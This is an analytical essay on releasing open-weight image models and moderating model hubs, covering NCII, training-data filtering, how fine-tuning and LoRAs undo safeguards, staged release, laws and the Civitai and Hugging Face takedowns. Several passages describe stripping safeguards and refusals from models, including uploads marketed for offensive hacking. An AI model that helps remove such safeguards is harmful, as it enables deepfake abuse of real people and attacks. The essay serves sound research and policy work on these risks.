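Scientists need a model's weights to study how it works inside, and for some research on security and safety. They also need a model that stays the same, because once a company retires a closed model, as companies regularly do, nobody can repeat the experiments that used it. Safety filters can also hinder research, such as simulations of online behavior that need the model to produce realistic abuse. But weights alone aren't enough to find out whether a model amplifies biases in its training data. Researchers also need the data, which many open developers keep private.

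Open models can also increase competition and spread power. A company that controls a closed model decides alone what text and images it may produce, for every country and profession that relies on it. With open weights, other people can make different choices, adapt the model to a neglected language or build a product without asking a competitor's permission. Using a variety of models also protects against shared failures. Kapoor and colleagues compare dependence on a single model to the Meltdown and Spectre flaws, which created security risks around the world because so many computers used similar chips. But open developers get less feedback from users, so they may find it harder to improve their models.

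Closed services also struggle to match the privacy of a model that people run themselves. Some promise not to keep customers' data, but customers can't always check.

These benefits may come from a small share of a model's use. One laboratory studying a model's weights could produce more value than thousands of people generating wallpaper, just as one rare misuse can do more harm than thousands of common ones. Counts of use also leave out the benefits of competition, because people who use only closed models gain too if open ones push prices down.

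Most of these benefits don't require an image model that can produce sexual pictures. Hospitals, small companies and most researchers would lose little if a developer filtered such pictures out of the training data and still published the weights. Their needs are a strong reason to publish weights, but they don't excuse the non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) that filtering would prevent.

Lawful adult expression depends on that ability and deserves real weight. Adults make sexual art and fiction for themselves, their partners and paying audiences. A filtered model is a real loss to them, because many closed services refuse to help and running a model at home keeps their sexual interests out of a company's records. Kamachee and colleagues accept that sexual AI content can be consensual and ethical, and note that some countries or states would probably protect consensual "nudification"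 as free speech.

The size of that loss also depends on which models people already have. Nobody can withdraw the older open models, so people who make lawful adult images with them can carry on. If the next model is filtered, they miss only an improvement in quality. They would have lost much more if Stability AI had filtered the first version of Stable Diffusion in 2022, when there was no comparable open model.

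## Deciding whether and how to release

A developer that has estimated a release's added harm and benefit has options besides publishing the weights or keeping them private. A sensible order is to forecast how people will use the model, test what it can do after people adapt it, choose safeguards, give a limited group access, and then decide whether to publish the weights. The developer should also write down before the release what evidence would change its next one, since it can't take back published weights.

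### Forecasting from the nearest earlier model

The best guide to how people will use a new model is how they used an earlier one that takes the same kind of input, produces similarly realistic output, runs on similar hardware and is about as easy to adapt. The earlier model can come from another company. For example, the developer of an image editor would learn more from the requests to AI Forensics' decoys than from the use of its own text-to-image model.

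Stable Diffusion's three generations offer a rough check of this method. For each generation, Kamachee and colleagues give the number of NSFW-tagged models on Civitai and the ratio of NSFW to SFW models. Their ratio for video models compares market shares instead of model counts. For Stable Diffusion, dividing the NSFW count by the ratio gives the number of SFW models.

| Generation | NSFW models | NSFW-to-SFW ratio | SFW models (derived) | NSFW share of all |
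|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x (2022) | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 | 33% |
| 2.x (November 2022) | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 | 17% |
| SDXL (July 2023) | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 | 41% |

A forecast of SDXL's use based on the generation just before it would have put the NSFW share at 17%, while one based on the older 1.x would have put it at 33%, much closer to the actual 41%. Kamachee and colleagues think Stability AI had gone back to training on sexual images, which would make 1.x the more similar model. But the 1.x forecast would still have been off by eight percentage points on the share and by a factor of two on the number of NSFW models, so a forecast should be a range. This check is also generous, because it uses counts from long after all three releases, which a forecaster would not have had.

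### Why Stable Diffusion 2 had so few NSFW models

Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, said the company filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion version 2 to protect children. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes him: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." A model trained on both can combine them into abusive images, even if its training data contained none.

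The fall from 37,075 NSFW models to 186, a factor of 199, looks like a triumph for filtering. But SFW models also fell, from about 75,700 to 930, a factor of 81. The ratio of NSFW to SFW models fell only by a factor of 2.45, and the two factors multiply to give the whole fall:

$$81 \times 2.45 \approx 199$$

If people had made as many SFW models for 2.x as for 1.x and only the ratio of NSFW to SFW models had changed, 2.x would have had about 15,100 NSFW models. It had 186 because people made hardly any models for it.

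The filter probably drove some users away. One Reddit user quoted by Kamachee and colleagues wrote that people abandoned the model because it couldn't make NSFW content. But Stability AI had also replaced the text encoder, the part of the model that interprets the user's prompt. OpenAI had trained the old encoder on data with many celebrities and artists, and the new one recognised far fewer. Meyer (2022) reports in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology* that this change made it harder to produce pictures of celebrities or imitate particular artists. Someone who made fantasy art in a favourite painter's style therefore had a good reason to stay with 1.x regardless of the filter. Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes to the model's design and the community's preferences may have contributed, and the counts don't show how much each cause mattered.

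The availability of version 1.x also made version 2's filter look more effective than it was. Mostaque pointed out that users could train NSFW content back into version 2, but few did, probably because 1.x could already produce it. More people would have made the effort if no unfiltered model had existed, so 186 is a poor forecast of what a filter would achieve in that case.

### When rivals do not filter

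A developer whose rivals don't filter is in much the same position as Stability AI was with Stable Diffusion 2. People who want to make non-consensual intimate imagery can use a rival's model. If everyone else switches too, the developer loses most of the benefits of its release and total misuse hardly changes.

That is still a weak argument for leaving the filter out of a model that is better than its rivals. The developer needs to keep its harmless users, and Stability AI made this harder by changing the encoder at the same time. A developer that wants to filter should avoid weakening other abilities in the same release and make the model good enough at ordinary work that people will tolerate the filter.

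Some recent evidence suggests that developers can filter harmful material out of training data and still produce a capable model. Black Forest Labs filtered nudity and pornography out of the training data for its FLUX.2 image models. The company reports in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that the models still rank among the most capable open image models. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but anyone can download the models and compare them.

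### Testing the model after adaptation

Most of the known misuse of open image models involves derived models, so testing only the model as released can miss most of the risk. The developer should adapt the model as a malicious user might, measure what it can then do, and compare it with rival open models adapted with the same effort. To test for NCII, the developer can use invented people or consenting adults. It can't lawfully produce CSAM, so that test would need a harmless stand-in.

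Few developers test versions of their models adapted for harm before release. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing so. Researchers also use different attacks and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) introduces a shared set of tests for language models that covers both malicious changes to a model and benign ones that unintentionally weaken its safeguards.

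Black Forest Labs' procedure for FLUX.2 is unusually thorough in other respects. Before each of its five open releases, the company had an outside firm, Cinder, try to produce NCII and CSAM with the model. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, some with pictures attached, and people judged the results. It tested several versions of each model during development and ran the same tests on leading open models from other companies to estimate marginal risk. The FLUX.2 models failed less than a tenth as often as the others. However, the company reports failure rates only relative to the worst model tested, so readers can't tell how often any of the models failed.

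The main gap in Cinder's tests is that they couldn't measure what happens after fine-tuning or with LoRAs, the most important known route to misuse. The nearest earlier models to FLUX.2 are the first Flux family, and 35% of the Flux LoRAs in Hawkins and colleagues' Civitai sample were deepfake models. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to be harder to get around than those of other models, but the tests can't confirm this for fine-tuned models or models used with LoRAs.

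### Which safeguards last

Anyone who downloads a model can switch off a separate filter, so only safeguards inside the weights have a chance of lasting. Developers can keep harmful material out of the training data or try to remove an ability after training.

Filtering the training data has been the most durable safeguard so far. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter discarded about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

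Still, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the 10,000 steps needed to reverse this safeguard would take less than $100 of computing, assuming that someone already had suitable data and the skill to use it. They also trained models of proteins without examples from viruses. Filtering weakened the larger models' knowledge of viral proteins more, and that knowledge cost more to restore, but only about $80 even for the largest model. The main obstacle may therefore be getting the data. That could be hard in specialised biology, but it is easy for sexual images because they are all over the internet.

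The evidence on filtering is worse for image models. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, studied whether removing pictures of children from the training data could prevent models from generating CSAM. They used pictures of children wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in. The best of more than 20 detection methods found only 94% of the children, which would leave millions of pictures of children in the largest datasets. Even after perfect filtering, further training restored the ability to generate the stand-in pictures. Filtering also made some harmless pictures, such as those of playgrounds, harder to produce.

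Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters for pictures of children offer no protection to open-weight models. Their standard for a safeguard is very high, requiring that adapting the model for abuse take about as much effort as training a new one from scratch. Kamachee and colleagues cite the same experiments but still recommend filtering, because they are concerned with casual offenders. These offenders don't need to adapt a model themselves if someone else has uploaded one, so a filter's effect on them depends on whether model hubs remove such uploads.

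Developers who say they filtered their training data may also mean very different amounts of work. Alibaba states in one sentence of its Wan 2.1 technical report that it filtered all its training data using NSFW scores. Yet of the ten model families that Kamachee and colleagues compared, Wan 2.x had the strongest evidence of disproportionate NSFW use. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering, and less well on simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

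Removing an ability after training is cheaper than starting again with cleaner data, but less durable. Developers often report that their removal methods withstand thousands of steps of further training, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best withstand only several hundred when other researchers test them. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) found in *A Few Steps Further* that all the defences they tested on language models weakened as training continued. Removal can also damage harmless abilities. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) gives the example of skin texture, which a model needs for ordinary portraits as well as for NSFW pictures.

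These methods are still useful against people who use the model unmodified. Black Forest Labs reports that further training before release cut FLUX.2's failures by 77% to 98%. A developer can use both data filtering and removal, but should base its estimate of harm on what the model does after users adapt it.

### Staged access and the value of waiting

A hosted trial lets a developer learn about misuse while it can still change its release plans, which is most useful when a release can't be undone.

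Suppose a developer thinks publishing its weights has a 60% chance of doing 50 units of net good and a 40% chance of doing 50 units of net harm. The expected value of publishing now is

$$0.6 \times 50 - 0.4 \times 50 = 10$$

Suppose instead that the developer first runs a hosted trial, which reveals which case is true but costs a tenth of the value through delay. It publishes only if the news is good, so the expected value is

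$$0.9 \times 0.6 \times 50 = 27$$

Publishing immediately already looked worthwhile, but waiting is worth 17 units more. If the trial gave the right answer only 80% of the time, waiting would still be worth a total of 18 units. At 60% it would be worth 9, and the developer would do better to publish at once. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the trial is reliable enough.

Hosted trials can miss abuse because people planning it may avoid a service that keeps records and wait for the weights. Casper and colleagues note that a developer offering hosted fine-tuning as a step towards an open release would usually not want to restrict the training data, since it wants to see realistic misuse. Leaving the data unrestricted may be reasonable for some risks, but for NCII the developer would be helping to make the abusive images. It can instead block and count those requests, much as the AI Forensics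 decoys recorded requests without fulfilling them.

Developers can also limit access by technical means. They can put part of the model on the user's device and keep the rest on their own server, though attackers can reconstruct the missing part if it is small. They can also encrypt a model so that it works only on inputs they have prepared, but Casper and colleagues say this is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters. Neither method protects a model once the developer publishes its full weights.

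For hacking, a developer can give defenders access first. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that this gives them a head start only if they finish deploying their protection before the public release and before attackers obtain a comparable model. If defenders take $1/\mu$ years on average, attackers take $1/\lambda$ years, both times follow an exponential distribution and the public release comes after $\tau$ years, the chance of a head start is

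$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years. If defenders need three months on average, two weeks of early access, the same length as Z.ai's delay before GLM-5.3, gives them a head start only 14% of the time. Six months raises this to 74%. Early access is much less useful against non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), because having an image generator doesn't help potential victims protect themselves.

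### A worked choice

Suppose a developer is choosing among three ways to release an image model. With unfiltered open weights, people would get 100 units of benefit from the model and do 100 units of harm with it. The other two options reduce both. Where an option denies people some benefit, they get half of it from other tools. Where it prevents some misuse, people carry out a fraction $s$ of that misuse with other tools. This fraction is the substitution rate. For an option with benefit $B$ and harm $H$, the net value across all tools is

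$$B + 0.5(100 - B) - \left[H + s(100 - H)\right]$$

| Option | Benefit | Harm | Net value if $s$ = 20% | If $s$ = 70% | If $s$ = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted only | 60 | 10 | 52 | 7 | −15.5 |
| Filtered open weights | 90 | 40 | 43 | 13 | −2 |
| Unfiltered open weights | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The net values simplify to $70 - 90s$ for hosting, $55 - 60s$ for filtered weights and zero for unfiltered weights, where $s$ is the substitution rate. Hosting is best when $s$ is below 50%, because it prevents the most misuse. Filtered weights are best from 50% to about 92%. Above that, unfiltered weights are best, because nearly all the misuse would happen anyway and restrictions mainly deprive people of benefits.

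The result is sensitive to how well the filter lasts. If people undo it and the filtered model's harm rises from 40 to 70, releasing filtered weights is best only between 75% and 83%. A developer that hasn't tested the model after adaptation could easily choose the wrong option.

Commey applies a one-time penalty to open releases because nobody can recall them. If the developer did the same, subtracting 6 units from each open option, hosting would remain best up to a substitution rate of 70%.

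Estimating the substitution rate is hard, partly because it differs between groups. Stable Diffusion users mostly stayed with an older model when the new one didn't suit them, which suggests a high rate among committed users. The sharp fall in Grok's images after X restricted the feature suggests a lower rate among casual ones. If the rate is 30% for casual users and 95% for committed ones, the best choice depends on each group's share of the misuse. If casual users account for 80% of it, the overall rate is 43% and the developer should choose hosting. If each group accounts for half, the overall rate is about 63% and filtered weights are better.

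In Commey's model, people who are denied the weights may find a substitute over time. In the baseline, 61% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of ordinary defenders would have found one after a year, so publishing the weights would give access to the remaining 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders. Casual offenders who would never find a substitute gain the most from publication. Restriction can therefore delay defenders more than skilled attackers and still prevent a lot of casual misuse.

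Commey compared four release policies across thousands of combinations of assumptions. Each policy was best under some combinations, and how often it was best depended strongly on the ranges chosen. Calculations like these help show which estimates matter, but they can't make up for poor estimates.

### What would change the next release

After a release, a developer has money and reputation at stake and can usually find a reason to dismiss bad news. It should therefore set its conditions beforehand, with a number, a date and a way of measuring each one. These examples are invented:

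| Evidence within six months of release | Change to the next release |
|---|---|
| Deepfake models receive over 20% of the downloads of derived models on the main hubs | Hosted access only, until tests with LoRAs show an improvement |
| A version that restores the filtered ability passes 10,000 downloads | Estimate harm as if there were no filter |
| Misuse of older models falls by as much as misuse of the new one rises | Use a higher substitution rate |

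The first threshold is realistic because deepfake models already received 21% of the Flux downloads in Hawkins and colleagues' Civitai sample. The third condition could justify fewer restrictions, and a developer should include conditions like it so that the evidence can support loosening them as well as tightening them.

Black Forest Labs monitors its hosted services and the open developer community, and asks websites to take down models that break its rules. The company doesn't specify in its announcement what findings would lead it to withhold a future model.

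### What developers disclose

Outsiders can check a developer's reasoning only if it publishes enough detail. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports and licences for the ten popular open video families and contacted some of the developers. They found very little:

- Two developers mentioned filtering NSFW training data. Alibaba's report had one sentence, and the developer of CogVideoX said by email that it had used some procedure.
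- Two mentioned testing for NSFW output. The report on Cosmos described tests for sexual content and CSAM, while the CogVideoX developer again gave no details.
- None mentioned removing abilities after training, testing the model after fine-tuning or releasing it in stages.
- Licences for five of the ten families prohibited NCII.

The developers may have taken precautions that they didn't report. Without those reports, researchers can't compare what developers did with how people later used the models, so they can't tell which precautions work. Developers also have little reason to disclose their precautions, because doing so can bring criticism that a silent competitor avoids.

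### Laws that judge safeguards

Some legislators have started to hold developers accountable for their safeguards. The Arkansas General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Deepfake Visual Material of a Sexual Nature* (2025), or Act 827, makes it a crime to knowingly create or distribute a realistic sexual deepfake of an identifiable person without that person's consent. It also allows two kinds of lawsuit against the provider or developer of the image generator used to make the deepfake.

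The state's attorney general can sue if the generator works from prompts and produced all or most of the image, and if the company "did not have reasonable safeguards in place". Victims can also sue, and the section that covers them doesn't mention safeguards. A literal reading would let a victim sue a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution, which would be far stricter than the copyright rule in the Cox case.

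The Act doesn't define "reasonable safeguards", and open models make the phrase hard to apply. If someone makes NCII with a base model from one company, a LoRA from a hobbyist and an app from a third person, it is unclear which of them developed the "image generation technology". A court would also have to decide whether a filter is reasonable when people can easily undo it. If safeguards have to withstand further training, current methods may all fall short, and the law would in effect ban open image models, whereas a developer who only has to make some effort might comply by writing one sentence about NSFW scores.

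Courts can also block laws for being vague. Inside Privacy reports that in March 2025 a federal court permanently blocked a different Arkansas law, on age checks for social media, because it was unconstitutionally vague and restricted speech based on its content. Act 827 is narrower because it punishes specific sexual images made without consent, but developers might respond by blocking lawful adult images too. Kamachee and colleagues also warn that some precautions, such as staged release, may be harder for academics and small companies than for large companies.

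Utah's HB 276, a 2026 bill, would make generation services and platforms liable for distributing fake intimate images without verified consent, but would protect those that adopt reasonable safeguards. That protection would give a careful company more certainty than the victims' section of the Arkansas Act does. It would also give companies a reason to keep records of their tests and filtering, since they would need them to show that their safeguards were reasonable.

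Such laws could help a developer whose rivals don't filter, because they impose a cost on the rivals too. They work best against companies that do business in the state. An Arkansas court would find it much harder to enforce a judgment against a foreign developer or an anonymous uploader.

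## Deciding what to take down

By the time a hub learns of an abusive model, a developer has published the base model and someone else has adapted it. The hub can't undo either step, but it can stop distributing a file or running a tool. It has to decide what to act against, which test to apply and how much evidence to require.

### Choosing the target

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sorts the technologies behind AI-generated NCII into 11 kinds, from training datasets to payment processors. Hubs are among the "developer platforms". The title refers to displacement, in which a new model or app soon replaces each one that comes down. A hub has five possible targets within its own site.

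| Target | What acting against it does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A derived model | Ends downloads of that file from this hub | Anyone with a copy can upload it again |
| An uploader | Removes a whole collection and slows further uploads | The person can open a new account, and may also have shared harmless models |
| A hosted tool | Stops the tool from answering requests at once | Someone can copy the code and run it elsewhere |
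| A search tag | Makes models harder to find by browsing | The files stay up, and moderators lose a label they could have used |
| The base model | Ends all downloads of it from this hub | Harmless users lose it too, and old copies keep working |

Banning uploaders can be efficient because a few accounts produce most deepfake models. Removing a hosted tool affects people without skill or hardware, who are the least able to switch to running a model at home.

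Hubs rarely act against a base model, and one case where a hub did began with the model's developer. Stability AI banned sexually explicit use of its models from 31 July 2025. According to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), the site removed the company's core models from its own image generator the day before the ban took effect. People who used the generator to make landscapes also lost those models.

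### Made for abuse, used for it or capable of it

A hub can ask whether someone made a model for abuse, whether people mostly use it for abuse, or whether it is merely capable of abuse. Gorwa and Veale distinguish three similar criteria.

The capability test is the easiest to carry out and the least useful for files. Nearly every good open image model can produce NCII after some adaptation, so a hub that applied the test strictly would have to remove nearly all of them. The test makes more sense for hosted tools, because whoever runs the tool can add a filter. A tool that undresses people on request can be used for abuse and lacks an obvious precaution.

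The use test requires records of use. The operator of a hosted tool may have them, but when people run a LoRA at home, the hub has little beyond the pictures they post, which aren't a representative sample.

For derived models, the remaining basis for removal is purpose. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy, for example, bans projects that are "designed for" making NCII or CSAM, or that encourage or promote it. Moderators consider the context, including how the maker configured and marketed the project.

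Context can show what a model is for even when its name doesn't. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes LoRAs of female celebrities whose file names or descriptions tied them to image generators built for pornography. Another model had a neutral file name, but its uploader kept it in a folder of openly pornographic models. These details don't prove what users did with the files, but they are good evidence of what the uploaders intended.

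### Why the same share can lead to different decisions

Suppose people make 1,000 images a month with a LoRA of one actress, and 600 of them are NCII. Removing the LoRA would do little harm to the people who make the other 400, and the actress never agreed to those images either. The hub can't remove only part of the model.

Now suppose people make a million images a month with the base model, and 60% of those are NCII too. If 95% of that NCII comes from derived models of particular people, the hub can remove those models first. Assume for simplicity that their images then disappear. That leaves 30,000 NCII images and 400,000 others, so the misuse share falls to

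$$\frac{30{,}000}{430{,}000} \approx 7\%$$

The argument for removing the base model has to rest on the remaining 7%, not the original 60%. Some of the misuse would move elsewhere instead of disappearing, but that would also happen if the hub removed the base model.

A base model can still fail the purpose test. If its developer trained it to make sexual images of children, the hub should remove it, no matter how many harmless images people have made with it.

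### How much evidence, and what kind of appeal

Moderators often can't be sure what a model is for. Let $p$ be the probability that it is abusive, $H$ the harm that removal would prevent if it is, and $B$ the benefit that removal would destroy if it isn't. Removal is the better choice if $pH > (1-p)B$, or

$$p > \frac{B}{B+H}$$

Suppose that leaving an abusive LoRA up for a year would do 240 units of harm, and wrongly removing a harmless one for a year would do 60. The hub should then remove any model that has more than a 20% chance of being abusive.

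A good appeal process lowers that threshold. If uploaders of harmless models could get them back within a month, a mistaken takedown would do only 5 units of harm, and the threshold would fall to 5 / 245, or about 2%. A hub that can hide and restore files quickly can therefore act on much weaker evidence than one whose decisions are final in practice. This works only if people with harmless models appeal and someone reads the appeals promptly.

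Anyone who uploads a model that generates sexual content of a real person should have to show that the person consented. Only the uploader could have that proof, and the person depicted may not know that the model exists. There is no equivalent consent form for a language model with its safeguards removed, so the hub needs other evidence of its purpose.

Hugging Face's usual reporting process suits some complaints better than others. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion on its page. That is fair to an uploader accused of breaking a licence, but a woman who has found a model of herself would have to draw attention to it to complain. The company also takes reports by email. In a letter released by the Joint Economic Committee, Senator Hassan asks the company to describe how someone could report a tool used to make NCII of them.

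People whose content Hugging Face removes can complain by email or go to a certified out-of-court body, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page from a service that tracks companies' terms. A hub should tell the uploader which rule a model broke, keep a private copy in case it has to restore the model, and have a second person decide any appeal. The advice to keep a copy doesn't apply to CSAM, because the law restricts who may keep it.

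### The Civitai ban

Before the ban, Civitai allowed models of real people but not sexual images of them. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) describes how users got around this rule by combining those models at home with models of particular sex acts. The people depicted ranged from film stars to private individuals.

Under pressure from payment companies in spring 2025, Civitai banned several extreme kinds of sexual content. It also made models of real people harder to find and stopped users from earning money with real people's likenesses, the technology news site 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Its card processor stopped serving it anyway, and from 23 May users could no longer buy the virtual currency used to pay for images or start new memberships, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site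 Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

Civitai's *Policy Update* (22 May 2025) announced a ban on all models and images of real people, even innocuous ones. The ban included fan art of a film character if the picture showed the actor. Civitai said it had to finish the removals that week to continue talks with new payment partners. It also cited the US Take It Down Act and the EU's AI Act, and said some likeness models might return once it could verify consent.

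Neither law required Civitai to delete models that generate fully clothed images of real people such as Harrison Ford. The payment partners' demands better explain why the ban was so broad. A blanket rule is also easier to apply, since moderators only have to decide whether a model depicts a real person. They don't have to judge what somebody intended to do with it, so satirists lost their models too.

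Civitai removed the models quickly, and they were gone when Maiberg searched the site a few days later. Users had started an archive earlier in the month, after the first signs of pressure from the payment processor. One of them said that "many thousands" of models had disappeared before anyone could save them, but the early warnings had still given the archivists weeks to work. A hub that plans a large removal would do better to hide the files before announcing the removal, and let uploaders retrieve their own work on request.

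The ban was also harder to apply to private people than to famous ones. Maiberg points out that automated systems would not recognise a private person. A moderator wouldn't either, so to find models of private people, the hub depends on honest labels or on a complaint from someone who knows the victim.

### The copies on Hugging Face

In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that over 5,000 of the models of real people that Civitai had deleted were on Hugging Face. Wagner and Cetinic had given the reporter a list of the deleted models, which numbered at least 50,000, and the reporter checked it against the archive.

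The figure of 50,000 is plausible. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models with the "Celebrity" tag at the end of 2024, and users were adding almost 2,400 a month. Five more months at that pace would bring the total to about 46,000, and the ban also covered models without the tag.

The copies had names such as "Test model", and nothing on their pages identified the person depicted. Hugging Face's moderators could therefore have searched the site for an actress's name and found nothing. People found the copies through an outside index.

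They could have searched for the files instead. Civitai identifies each file by its hash, a short code calculated from its contents, and Wagner and Cetinic's list included the hashes. Identical files have the same hash even if their names differ. Altering a file changes its hash, but a hub can then compare the weights themselves, as researchers do to trace a derived model to its parent.

According to Transformer, the models were still up more than a week after the first report. Its reporter then sent Hugging Face a list of web addresses, and by 24 July the company had removed only some of those models. It had not banned the few accounts that had uploaded most of them. One sexual model of a teenage-looking actress had been on the site for almost five months, so it must have gone up well before the Civitai ban.

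Nobody has published how long Hugging Face usually takes to remove such models. One copy uploaded in late May was still there on 24 July, about two months later, but the models reporters write about aren't a random sample. The company may have quietly removed others within hours. It told Transformer that its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, but did not answer when asked whether it looked for such content itself or waited for reports.

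### The net effect of a takedown

By number of models, the Civitai ban looks like a success. Civitai deleted 50,000 and 5,000 reappeared, for a net reduction of 45,000, or 90%. But a model that nobody downloads matters much less than a popular one, so a better measure weights each model by its downloads:

$$\text{net effect} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{removed}} d_i \;-\; \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{reappeared}} d'_j$$

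Here $d_i$ is the number of monthly downloads model $i$ received before the ban, and $d'_j$ is the number the copy of model $j$ receives now.

The archivists probably saved popular models first. The next table uses invented popularity figures to show how much this could matter. The last column assumes that each copy gets only a quarter of the original model's downloads because it is hard to find.

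| Average popularity of the 5,000 compared with the other 45,000 | Their share of the old downloads | Net fall if copies keep all their downloads | Net fall if they keep a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 10% | 90% | 97.5% |
| 5 times as popular | 36% | 64% | 91% |
| 20 times as popular | 69% | 31% | 83% |

The bottom row is plausible. In Hawkins and colleagues' data, the 100 most popular "Celebrity" models averaged about 34 times as many downloads as "Celebrity" models overall.

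Several of the numbers needed for a real answer are missing:

- how often people downloaded each deleted model in the months before the ban
- which models reappeared, and how often people download the copies
- how many copies are on other sites or pass privately between users
- what people did when they couldn't find a model

Researchers with old snapshots of Civitai could estimate the first. Hugging Face could supply the second for its own site. The third can only be a minimum, because the 5,000 copies are only those that one reporter found on one hub.

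The last gap is the most serious, because a large fall in downloads may not mean a similar fall in NCII. People who had already downloaded a model still have it, and others may have switched to an image editor that needs only a photograph. Maiberg quotes one prolific maker of NCII who complained that the removals had affected them, which is some evidence that the ban hurt committed users as well as casual ones. But this is one person's remark from the first few days, and Maiberg expected the disruption to be brief.

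### Hugging Face's rules

Hugging Face bases its policy on consent. *Announcing our new Community Policy* explains that consent covers both what users see and how people's identities are represented. Yet 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbids a model of a real person. The company bans sexual content made without explicit consent, but this ban applies to a LoRA of an actress only if the LoRA counts as sexual.

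That helps to explain why thousands of likeness models stayed up. Two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, for example, and someone might well want those for satire. But the same explanation doesn't apply to the models with openly pornographic file names that stayed up, since those broke the policy on any reading.

The version of the policy that ConductAtlas captured in August 2026 also requires users, before they upload anything, to take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that people could use a model to generate CSAM or terrorist material. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, and it has reserved the right to moderate other kinds of content as machine learning changes. These powers are enough for it to act against deepfake models, so the difficulty is in how it uses them.

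### One hacking model removed, others left

The policy also restricts content designed to disrupt systems or gain unauthorised access. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had openly marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found in November that similar models were still on the site. The same uploader offered several other models that it advertised as unrestricted, and required users to accept conditions before downloading one of them. Other uploaders advertised models for offensive hacking, and the makers of one claimed that their model had written working ransomware in tests.

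Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the rest. It may have had a good reason, such as a specific complaint or evidence of an attack. Without an explanation, uploaders can't tell which models break the rule, and some will conclude that the problem was the model's name.

Defenders of models with their safeguards removed argue that removing refusals doesn't show a harmful purpose. Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing refusals, regards the safeguards as censorship. Refusals can also block legitimate security work. Removing them makes a model more willing to answer security professionals and novelists as well as criminals.

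This argument is right about purpose. Hugging Face's rule depends on what a model is designed for, and the change is the same whatever its maker intended. Even the word "offensive" is weaker evidence of a harmful purpose than it seems, because security professionals use it for authorised tests in which they attack a client's systems. GitHub's similar rule for hacking tools, *Active Malware or Exploits*, allows people to post dual-use material for research but not to use the site in direct support of unlawful attacks.

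A hub may still have reason to refuse some of these models. Woodward, the University of Surrey researcher, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering the finished models to everyone. Instead of judging the uploader's purpose, a hub could restrict versions of the few models that are most capable of hacking and leave the thousands of weaker ones up. That would require a capability test and a rule openly based on risk.

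Andrew Arditi, one of the researchers who discovered how to switch off refusals inside a model, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn" about whether hubs should host the resulting models.

### How enforcement spoils the data

Uploaders respond to takedowns by hiding what their models are for. After a ban, a hub's records may show much less misuse than there is.

Suppose a hub has 10,000 models, of which 1,000 are deepfake models tagged as such. The hub bans deepfake models, and its moderators remove 600. The uploaders of another 350 delete the tag and choose a dull name, and the uploaders of the other 50 do nothing. Judging by tags, the share of deepfake models has fallen from 10% to 0.5%, but 400 remain among the hub's 9,400 models, so the true share is 4.3%. Counting tags gives a 95% drop in the number of deepfake models, when the actual drop is 60%.

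Differences in how openly uploaders label their models can make one hub look better than another. A strict hub where uploaders use coded names may appear to have fewer deepfake models than a lax hub where they label them openly. Comparisons between base models from different periods have the same problem. A base model released after Civitai's ban will have few openly labelled deepfake LoRAs on the site, however much people use it for deepfakes privately.

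Enforcement can also make the figures too high. For *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (2026), Benjamin Shultz audited European politicians' exposure to sexual deepfakes by searching for their names on Google. 47 search records from a deepfake site were still appearing more than a month after the authorities had seized it. A count of search results would have included material that nobody could open any more.

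Before a hub enforces a new ban, it should save a snapshot of the affected pages, with their tags, download counts and file hashes, so that it can recognise the same files later. After the ban, it should test a random sample of all models, including those with innocent names, by generating pictures with them. The share of models in that sample that break the ban doesn't depend on how uploaders describe them.

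Two separate searches can also give a rough idea of how many models remain hidden. If one finds $n_1$ models, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ of them appear in both, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If a search by hash finds 100 deepfake models and a search by test images finds 80, with 20 in common, the estimated total is 400. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. It assumes that a model missed by the first search is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. Some models will be hard to find by either search, so the real total is probably higher.

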